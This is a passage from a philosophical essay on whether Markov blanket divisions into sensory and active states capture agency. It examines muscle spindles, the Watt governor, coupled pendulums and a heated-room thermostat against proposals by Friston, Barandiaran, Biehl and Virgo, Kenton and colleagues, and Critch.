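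In Friston's brain-scan study, the slow patterns of activity at coarser scales can combine sensory and active variables, so a label at one scale may not apply at the next.

Combining a blanket variable with one outside the blanket does more damage, because the new set of variables may no longer be a blanket. Suppose an engineer records the thermometer's error, S − E, instead of its reading, S. The controller's average, M, still responds to the reading, which equals the error plus the room temperature, E. The equation for M therefore contains E, so the error and the heater's output do not separate the controller from the room. The room itself has not changed, and the error is a sensible variable for testing thermometers.

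### Spindles, hair cells and touch

The mixed variables so far have been products of the description, or simple cases such as a wall between two rooms. But some sense organs also seem to be mixed, because the nervous system controls them directly:

- **Muscle spindles** are stretch sensors inside muscles. They fire faster when the muscle lengthens, but motor neurons also tighten small fibres within them, which changes their sensitivity.
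- **Outer hair cells** in the inner ear respond to sound by changing length, which amplifies the vibration. Nerve fibres from the brainstem end on these cells and can turn the amplification down.
- **The skin of a fingertip** changes shape according to what it touches and how hard the person presses.

A defender of the division can reply that a finer description separates the two influences. If we count the activity of the spindle's motor neurons as an active state, M influences the motor neurons, and the motor neurons influence the spindle. An arrow from A to S is one of the eight permitted, so the spindle is sensory. The same reply works for touch if we include the level of muscle activity. The finger's position and the shape of its skin are then sensory states that depend on both the muscles and the object.

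The reply is convincing for spindles and for touch, because physiologists can record from motor neurons and muscles separately. It is less satisfying for the outer hair cell. The voltage across the cell's membrane controls its length, and it depends both on sound, which bends the bristles on top of the cell, and on the fibres from the brainstem. We can separate these influences in three ways:

| What we add to the description | Label of the cell's voltage |
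|---|---|
| Activity of the brainstem fibres, as an active state | Sensory |
| Bending of the bristles, as a sensory state | Active |
| Both | Either |

Each description satisfies the four equations, as long as nothing else carries influence across the blanket. But the descriptions differ on whether the voltage is a sensory or an active state, and adding every available detail doesn't settle the question. Leaving it open may be right for a cell that both detects sound and amplifies it.

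Refining the wall into two layers is enough. The outer layer exchanges heat with one room and the inner layer, and the inner layer exchanges heat with the outer layer and the other room. This gives the chain E–S–A–M, which obeys the four equations. A third layer in the middle would cause no problems, but it could be labelled either sensory or active.

Thinner layers also require more frequent sampling. Heat takes about a quarter as long to cross a layer half as thick, so after halving the layers we have to sample four times as often to keep the forbidden arrows equally weak. We can't keep halving the layers forever, because temperature is an average over many molecules and means little for a layer one molecule thick.

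Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with the knee-jerk reflex. In their diagram, a doctor's intention leads to a hammer blow, and the patient's intention leads to a command from the cortex. Both act on neurons in the spinal cord, which make the leg kick. If the command is internal, the spinal neurons are its child, and the hammer blow enters the blanket as their other parent, even though it comes from the doctor. If the spinal neurons are internal instead, the hammer blow and the command are both sensory, and the patient's own decision to kick becomes an input from outside.

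They expect the objection that this diagram is too coarse, since the hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spinal cord. But they doubt that we can find the last cause before the inside begins. They quote Anderson, who argues that there is always a closer cause, until we reach the chemicals at the nearest synapse or "the ions at the last gate".

This regress is a serious problem for anyone who believes that an organism has one true sensory surface. It is less serious for the four equations, which only require that some variables carry influence in and others carry it out. A defender of the division can stop at the first description that satisfies the equations, but she has to name the extra variables and show that the forbidden arrows are absent. If she only says that some finer description would separate the influences, no observation could count against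 the division.

### Do the labels belong to the world?

These examples support the main argument of Bruineberg and colleagues, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A Markov blanket consists of conditional independencies among the variables of a model.
2. Which independencies hold depends on the model's variables and its level of detail.
3. Scientists prefer the model that explains their data most economically, so their choice depends on which data they have and what they want to explain.
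4. The location of a blanket therefore depends at least partly on modelling choices.
5. Treating the blanket as a physical boundary requires a further premise about how the model relates to the world, and the mathematics does not supply one.

For the third premise, Bruineberg and colleagues note that measurements of blood flow, which average over many neurons, can't support a model of individual neurons. They also find a choice of this kind in Friston's primordial soup simulation. Its subsystems interacted chemically and also pushed and pulled on each other, but Friston used only the chemical interactions to find the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues see no justification for leaving out the forces.

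They say that treating the blanket as part of the organism confuses a model with the thing it models. They quote a 2019 paper in which Ramstead and others call Markov blankets "a result of the system's dynamics" and later describe "placing" one around *Homo sapiens*. They argue that if we can place blankets wherever we like, we can't also use them to find where an organism ends.

The first four premises seem correct, and the sampled room and the sum and difference of S and A both prove the second. But a quantity can depend on a description without being merely a tool for the person who uses it. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, yet it is a fact that the train is moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Similarly, once we have fixed the variables and the time step, it is a fact about the heated room that warming the air does not directly change the heater.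 We can check this by changing E while holding S, A and M fixed. The argument is therefore a good reason not to infer an organism's boundary from the mathematics alone, but it does not show that the labels are fictional.

From the heated room's continuous equations, we can calculate which forbidden arrows will appear at any sampling interval, but we can't always recover those equations from the coefficients for an interval of 10 alone. This is a reason to prefer the finer time step, regardless of which labels we would like.

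The journal published the paper together with 35 commentaries, which disagree with it in different ways. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the distinction between using a blanket as a tool and taking it to be real, but see a continuum between the two instead of a sharp divide. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, take a realist position and challenge the paper's criticism. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that Bruineberg and colleagues do not go far enough, because even if we accept Friston blankets as a theoretical construct, they cannot do what supporters of the free energy principle want.

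Claims about sensory and active states plausibly fall on a continuum between convention and testable fact. The border between optic nerve and brain depends on a convention, but a physiologist can test whether signals travel only one way along the nerve. A single labelled diagram may contain both kinds of claim.

Several years before this exchange, the philosopher Andy Clark accepted in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that blankets are multiple and changeable, and argued that this is not a defect. He was responding to Hohwy, who holds that the mind begins at the sensory receptors and ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain delivers its motor predictions. Hohwy objected that if a notebook could be part of someone's mind, there would be two overlapping agents in one organism, one with the notebook and one without.

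Clark replies that nested and overlapping blankets are normal and that "no blanket or set of blankets is privileged in and of itself". Which blanket matters depends on what we want to explain. When a person is using a cane, it makes sense to put the sensory edge at its tip, and if she loses the cane, the edge moves back to her hand. If a surgeon replaced someone's lens with one that could detect infrared light, perhaps only surgeons would still care about the border between the new lens and the old eye.

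Clark also shows that drawing a blanket doesn't settle what belongs to the mind. He describes an experiment in which Botox injections stiffened people's faces and slowed their reading of emotional sentences. This suggests that facial movements help people process emotional language, but it leaves open whether the movements are part of that process or only an input to it. Asking whether the face is inside "the" blanket only repeats that question, because we could draw one blanket that includes the face and another that leaves it out.

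Although Clark and Bruineberg reach different conclusions, both deny that the mathematics determines a single boundary. A movable boundary is useful for explaining how a tool changes what a person can sense and do, and moving it mostly just renames the variables. It is a problem only for someone using the blanket to determine where the person ends.

A boundary that changes completely is the harder case for Clark. A caterpillar crawls and eats leaves, while the butterfly it becomes flies and drinks nectar, so the two share few sensory and active states. Clark suggests identifying the animal with the whole process that builds one boundary after another. That is a sensible view of animals, but something other than S and A must then connect the stages, such as the genes that control the transformation.

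## What the division contributes to agency

A thermostat, a steam engine's governor and a pendulum on a shared beam all have sensory and active states under a suitable description. A pendulum is hardly an agent, so agency must require more than the division. The division identifies a channel into a system and a channel out of it, but not whether the system uses them to achieve anything. Friston, Critch and two other groups of researchers have proposed further requirements, which differ on whether the heated room counts as an agent.

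### From a boundary to an agent

*Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* argues that active states depend on internal states and not on external ones, so a creature will look as if it acts on its beliefs about the outside. A bolder version drops "look as if":

1. A system with a boundary has sensory states S and active states A.
2. A influences the external states E.
3. A depends on the internal states M.
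4. M carries information about E.
5. Therefore the system acts on what it senses.

The four equations permit the arrows from A to E and from M to A but do not require them, so premises 2 to 4 are separate claims about each system. Three simple machines give these results:

| Premise | Heated room | Watt governor | Two pendulums |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boundary has S and A | Yes | Yes | Only if we split the beam |
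| A influences E | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a split beam |
| A depends on M | Yes | Only in a finer description | Yes, with a split beam |
| M carries information about E | About the past temperature | Yes, in a finer description | Yes |

In the evenly balanced heated room, the controller's memory M is uncorrelated with the present temperature. But M has a correlation of about 0.40 with the temperature one unit of time earlier, so the controller uses outdated information.

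The conclusion does not follow from the four premises. Suppose M contains both a temperature log and a timer, and only the timer switches the heater. A then depends on M, and M carries information about E, but the temperature makes no difference to the heater. We must also require that the part of M that drives the heater carries information about E. We can test this by holding a match under the thermometer and checking whether the heater responds.

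### The Watt governor

A Watt governor regulates a steam engine with two weighted arms on a spindle. The engine turns the spindle, and the arms swing outward as it speeds up. Through a linkage, the rising arms close the steam valve, which slows the engine down again. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, use these standard equations, where ψ is the angle of the arms, v is how fast that angle changes, and ω is the speed of the engine:

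- rate of change of ψ = v
- rate of change of v = (nω)² sin ψ cos ψ − (g/l) sin ψ − (b/m) v
- rate of change of ω = (k cos ψ − G) / I

Here n is the gear ratio, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms, b is friction and m is the mass of each weight. The constant k relates the position of the arms to the engine's torque, G is the torque of the load, and I is the flywheel's moment of inertia.

If the engine's speed is external, it influences v but not ψ, and ψ influences the engine. Under the four equations, we can therefore label v sensory and ψ active. These are the governor's only variables, so it has no internal state for A to depend on. We can add one by describing the governor in more detail. If the belt to the spindle and the linkage to the valve both have some slack, the spindle's speed can be sensory, the arms internal and the valve active. The governor then satisfies every premise,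 although it works much as before.

Baltieri and colleagues go further and describe the governor as if it perceived and acted. The observation is the angle of the arms, and the action is the opening of the valve. They assume that a hidden state x produces the angle:

- ψ = x + z
- rate of change of x = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

The terms z and w are noise, and ψ₀ is the angle at which the arms settle. If α is very large, the best estimate of x moves almost immediately to ψ₀. The action a then reduces free energy by reducing the prediction error, ψ − ψ₀:

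rate of change of a = −sin(ψ₀) (k/I) (ψ − ψ₀)

This matches the equation for the engine's speed near equilibrium. Baltieri and colleagues get the match by setting the precision of the observation to k/I, the action's effect on the angle to sin ψ₀ and the learning rate to 1. The freedom to choose these values is part of their argument that nearly any system can be described this way, and that looking for the model inside the governor would be a category mistake. The uncertainties z and w belong to whoever describes the machine. Seth and colleagues similarly say that the governor *is* a model of its environment, from an observer's point of view, but does not *have* one.

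The governor's supposed goal, ψ₀, also changes with the load. Once the machine has settled, cos ψ₀ = G/k and the engine's speed is proportional to 1/√G. If the load increases by 21%, the engine settles at a speed about 9% lower, and the "preferred" angle falls too. A target that the load sets is hard to distinguish from an ordinary equilibrium.

Baltieri and colleagues note that one could equally call the engine the agent and the governor its environment. Every system that obeys the four equations allows this exchange of roles. They suggest looking for an asymmetry between the two sides, an idea they take from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde.

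### Two pendulums on a beam

Kirchhoff and colleagues consider two pendulum clocks hanging from a movable beam. Each clock shakes the beam, the beam shakes the other clock, and the two synchronise. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the beam as the blanket, with its velocity as the sensory state and its position as the active state.

The child rule gives the same labels, since the external pendulum directly changes the beam's velocity but not its position. But both pendulums push on the beam, so its velocity is a mixed variable and has no label under the four equations. The mechanics cause a further problem, because the beam moves a pendulum by accelerating, and its acceleration at any moment depends on both pendulums. Once we eliminate the acceleration from the equations, each pendulum directly influences the other, so E influences M.

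To repair this, we can cut the beam in two, join the halves with a spring and hang one pendulum from each half. The half next to the external pendulum is then sensory, and the half next to the internal one is active. None of the forbidden arrows remains. When the pendulums synchronise, the position of one carries information about the position of the other. All the premises then hold, and they would still hold if we swapped the pendulums, so if the argument made one of them an agent, it would make the other an agent too.

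### Causes and reasons

An action done for a reason needs more than an internal cause. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. He knows he could do this by loosening his grip, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens it. His belief and desire are internal states that cause his hands to move, and this movement affects the man on the rope, but he did not let go for a reason.

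Reasons usually refer to what an action would bring about. If someone opens a window to cool a room, the effect of an open window helps explain why she moved her hand. In terms of arrows, A → E is part of the explanation for M → A. A system can have both arrows without this connection. For instance, the inner half of the beam moves the external pendulum, but this effect does not explain why the internal pendulum pulls on the beam. In the heated room, the connection exists because an engineer wired the controller to the heater in order to warm the room, so the reason was the engineer's.

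This standard may be too high for simple creatures. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers usually start from human intentional action, which makes it hard to give a positive account of more elementary agency. A bacterium that swims towards sugar seems to do something, even if it lacks the kind of reasons the climber might have had.

Kirchhoff and colleagues distinguish the pendulums' "mere active inference" from "adaptive active inference", in which a system selects among actions using a model of their future consequences. To illustrate the difference, they imagine pendulums that could jump from beam to beam in search of others. The model of future consequences connects an action with its expected effects, but having a Markov blanket does not imply having such a model.

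### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), list three conditions for agency:

- **Individuality:** the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the line.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of its interaction with the environment and modulates that interaction.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates the interaction according to norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail.

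They require all three, because each can be present without agency:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if osmosis benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

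The tremor is the clearest counterexample to the argument from the division. Activity in the nervous system causes the movement, which affects things outside, but the person is not doing it. The kitten shows that a system can benefit from an exchange without controlling it.

The individuality condition is needed because an observer can group objects however she likes. A pen, a lamp and a table form a "workplace" because someone finds the grouping useful. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would need another, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because its reactions produce the membrane and the membrane keeps the reactions going.

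Having a Markov blanket is not enough to meet this condition. Kirchhoff and colleagues write that any system with a blanket embodies processes of self-generation, but the pendulum clocks in their own example are a counterexample, because neither the clocks nor the beam makes or repairs anything.

Barandiaran and colleagues then give a definition that does not use sensory and active states. An agent is a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation. The network also regulates its exchange with the environment in a way that helps to maintain it. The processes could be habits or patterns of brain activity, so the network need not be a living body. A separate regulator with a fixed norm does not qualify, because it acts as an external constraint on the rest of the system. An ordinary thermostat therefore does not make a room an agent.

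In a later paper, *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) summarises agents as having actions instead of events, norms instead of laws, and goals instead of equilibria. The heated room's average temperature is an equilibrium. It is a goal for the people who live there but not for the controller, which loses nothing if the room freezes.

### Two channels without an asymmetry

The division does not provide even an asymmetry between the two sides. S carries influence inward and A carries it outward, so each side has one channel for influencing the other and one for responding to it.

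Barandiaran and colleagues considered two other ways of finding an asymmetry. One is to ask which side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and still controls its flight. The other is to measure which side's changes better predict the other's. But for most of the way down, a person who dives from a cliff moves much like one who falls, so this measure would hardly distinguish diving from falling.

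They settle on modulation. Writing X for the state of the agent, their equations are

- rate of change of X = F(X, E), under conditions Q
- rate of change of E = G(X, E), under conditions Q
- change in p = H(X), for some period of time

Here p is one of the conditions in Q. The first two lines treat the agent and the environment alike, and only the last line adds an asymmetry. For example, a diver who leaves solid ground changes the conditions under which gravity acts on her, and gravity then makes her fall.

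The list of arrows doesn't capture this difference. Suppose the controller operates a shutter in front of the thermometer, and let p be how far the shutter is open. The thermometer's equation becomes

rate of change of S = −S + pE + ω_S

The shutter is an active state because the controller moves it and the room does not. The four equations allow it to influence S. A heater next to the thermometer also has an arrow from A to S, but it only raises the reading, whereas the shutter changes how strongly the room affects it. The original heated room has neither a shutter nor a heater next to the thermometer, and all its arrows have constant strengths, so neither side modulates the exchange.

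Environments can modulate an exchange too, for example when a storm blows a window open. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require an agent to modulate the exchange systematically and repeatedly. They acknowledge that this account is incomplete, and it is not enough for their own cases. They call the tremor asymmetric partly because the person supplies its energy, although they had rejected energy as a general criterion.

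### Kinds of particle

Friston and colleagues stay closest to the division. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, a "particle" consists of the internal, sensory and active states together. They classify particles by which of these states exist and which influence which:

- Inert particles have no active states, whereas active particles do.
- In ordinary active particles, the active states can influence the internal states directly.
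- Strange particles, as described earlier, lack this direct influence.

Dissipative particles differ from conservative ones, in which random fluctuations are negligible. Strange particles rank highest because their active states do not directly influence their internal states. A strange particle therefore looks as if it infers its own actions, which gives it apparent agency.

This test only requires checking the arrows. In the heated room, no arrow runs from A to M, because the heater affects the memory only by warming the room, which warms the thermometer. So a basic thermostat is a strange particle by this test. If the definition also requires A to influence S directly, we can meet that requirement by moving the heater next to the thermometer.

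This is a poor result for a grade that is supposed to indicate agency. If an engineer improves the controller by giving it a record of its own commands, this adds an arrow from A to M and makes the thermostat ordinary. The room is also a strange particle if we treat it as the inside, because its active state is then the thermometer, which has no direct effect on the room's temperature. The proposal therefore needs the words "looks as if". The classification may identify systems that we could usefully describe as inferring their actions, but it does not distinguish the controller from the room.

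*Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (2025) adds that the free-energy description applies most naturally to agents that keep returning to states near those they have occupied before. The heated room also does this. The paper takes the Markov blanket, or "set of inputs and outputs", as given.

### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a machine's internal states can stand for beliefs. They begin with a machine that has inputs, internal states and outputs. An interpretation consists of an imagined POMDP, including a reward, and a map that assigns a belief about its hidden state to each internal state. It has to pass two tests:

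- Whenever an input moves the machine from one internal state to another, the assigned belief must change as Bayes' rule prescribes.
- The machine's outputs must be optimal for the beliefs assigned to it.

On this view, an agent is a system together with such an interpretation. This is stricter than finding a POMDP for a record of behaviour, which is always possible, because the interpretation must also fit the machine's internal states.

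Suppose a simplified thermostat stores only its latest reading, "cold" or "warm", and we interpret it as having beliefs about a temperature that never changes, based on an unreliable thermometer. A second "warm" reading should then strengthen its belief that the room is warm, as in the earlier example of the fixed bit. But the memory is in the same state after both readings, so it cannot represent both the weaker and the stronger belief. This interpretation fails unless the belief is a certainty that no reading can change.

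Imagine instead a world where the temperature can change and the thermometer is always right, so the latest reading contains all the relevant information. Heating usually warms a cold room but makes no difference to a warm one, and the reward is high for warmth, with a small penalty for using fuel. The optimal policy is then to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. We can therefore interpret the simple thermostat as wanting a warm room, even if its actual thermometer makes mistakes.

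This freedom lets Biehl and Virgo attribute false beliefs to a system, which any theory of agency should allow. But it also makes interpretations easy to find. Even the backwards-wired controller described earlier, which heats warm rooms, is optimal in an imagined world where heaters cool rooms and the aim is to stay cool. Every machine has at least one trivial interpretation, in which there is only one hidden state, so the belief never has to change, and every outcome has the same reward, so every output is optimal.

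Noise creates the opposite problem. In the full equations for the heated room, random fluctuations can move the memory from one value to any other after the same reading. Since a belief must not change without evidence, all these values would strictly have to stand for the same belief, which would leave only trivial interpretations. A test for real machines would therefore have to allow approximate beliefs.

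We need a further condition to separate useful interpretations from empty ones. Seth and colleagues offer one for the related claim that a system *has* a model. That claim should lead to testable predictions we would not otherwise have made. Attributing beliefs and wants to the simple thermostat probably gives us no predictions that we couldn't get from its wiring diagram.

Biehl and Virgo need the division to be given in advance, because their machine already has separate inputs and outputs. They do not need the actual external states, because the hidden state is part of the imagined POMDP.

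### Changing what actions do

*Discovering agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. Its causal diagrams contain the usual variables, such as the temperature and a heater's setting, and a "mechanism" for each variable, the rule by which it responds to the others. An experimenter can change one rule and see whether another changes in response.

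They use a thermostat as an example. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat keeps following its old rule, so it is not an agent. But a designer who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

The heated room shows why the rule relating the heater's setting to past readings matters, as well as the heater's output. Suppose a steady draught would lower the temperature by 1 degree without a controller. With the controller, the temperature falls by only half a degree. If someone doubles the heater's effect, the temperature falls by a third of a degree. The heater's average setting also changes, but the rule stays the same. If someone reverses the heater's effect, the same rule adds to the cooling, and the temperature falls without limit.

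Suppose a learning controller occasionally adjusts the heater slightly, records which way the temperature moves, and reverses its rule if the temperature moves the wrong way. Its rule for heating then depends on what heating does, so A → E helps to explain M → A, as it does when someone acts for a reason. The sensory and active states have the same labels whether or not the controller adapts.

The result depends on what we count as a rule. The learning controller could store "heat when cold" or "cool when cold" as a bit in its memory. We could then say it follows one larger rule that never changes, which is to test the heater, store the result and act accordingly. Kenton and colleagues can distinguish the two controllers only if their diagram treats the stored bit as part of a mechanism. The result also depends on the time span. An insect may follow a fixed instinct all its life, but natural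 selection would have changed that instinct if its effects had been different.

This is the only one of the four proposals that derives part of the division. It needs a list of variables but no labels for them. Experiments identify the decisions, which are the variables whose rules adapt to their effects. The observations are the variables that those rules use. To find what the agent is aiming at, Kenton and colleagues remove an outcome's further effects and check whether the agent's rule still responds to that outcome.

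However, decisions found in this way need not be active states under the four equations. When a person reaches for a cup, her muscles may be active states, but they respond to motor commands by fairly fixed rules, so the decision is made further inside the system. Finding decisions this way also requires an experimenter to change mechanisms, which is much harder than recording them.

### Decisions that preserve the boundary

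Critch's definition of a living system adds self-preservation. The test is to follow a system over time and see whether its decisions keep its boundary intact and its decision rule accurate.

The requirement has a weaker and a stronger reading. If decisions only have to avoid damaging the boundary, the heated room passes, because nothing the controller normally does affects its casing. A locked safe would also pass. If decisions have to help maintain the boundary, the heated room fails, because the casing would last just as long if the heater stayed off.

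The stronger version comes closer to the norms that Barandiaran and colleagues describe, because the system has something to lose. But a thermostat can pass after a small change to its surroundings. If an overheated boiler would melt the controller's casing, turning the boiler down preserves the boundary, although the controller still follows the same rule. The requirement also excludes some clear cases of action. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and people sometimes knowingly give up their lives for others. Critch could apply the test to the colony or to the person's earlier life, but the sting and the sacrifice are still actions that destroy the individual's boundary.

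Critch defines decision rules in terms of the division, so he needs it as an input. We cannot infer from the sensory and active labels whether a system preserves itself.

### Four results for one room

To compare the proposals, we can apply them to the original heated room and to a modified one. The modified room has the learning controller, mounted next to a boiler that would melt its casing if it overheated:

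| Proposal | Original room | Modified room | Role of the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friston and colleagues | Strange particle | Strange particle | Input |
| Biehl and Virgo | A simplified, noise-free version can be an agent that wants warmth | Also needs beliefs about what the heater does | Input |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent, unless we include the designer | Agent | Partly derived from experiments |
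| Critch, stronger version | Does not maintain its boundary | Maintains its boundary if it turns the boiler down in time | Input |

The controller's status changes under the tests of Kenton and Critch, although its sensory and active states are the same in both rooms. Even the modified controller does not meet the criteria of Barandiaran and colleagues. It can prevent its casing from melting, but a factory made the casing and the controller cannot repair it.
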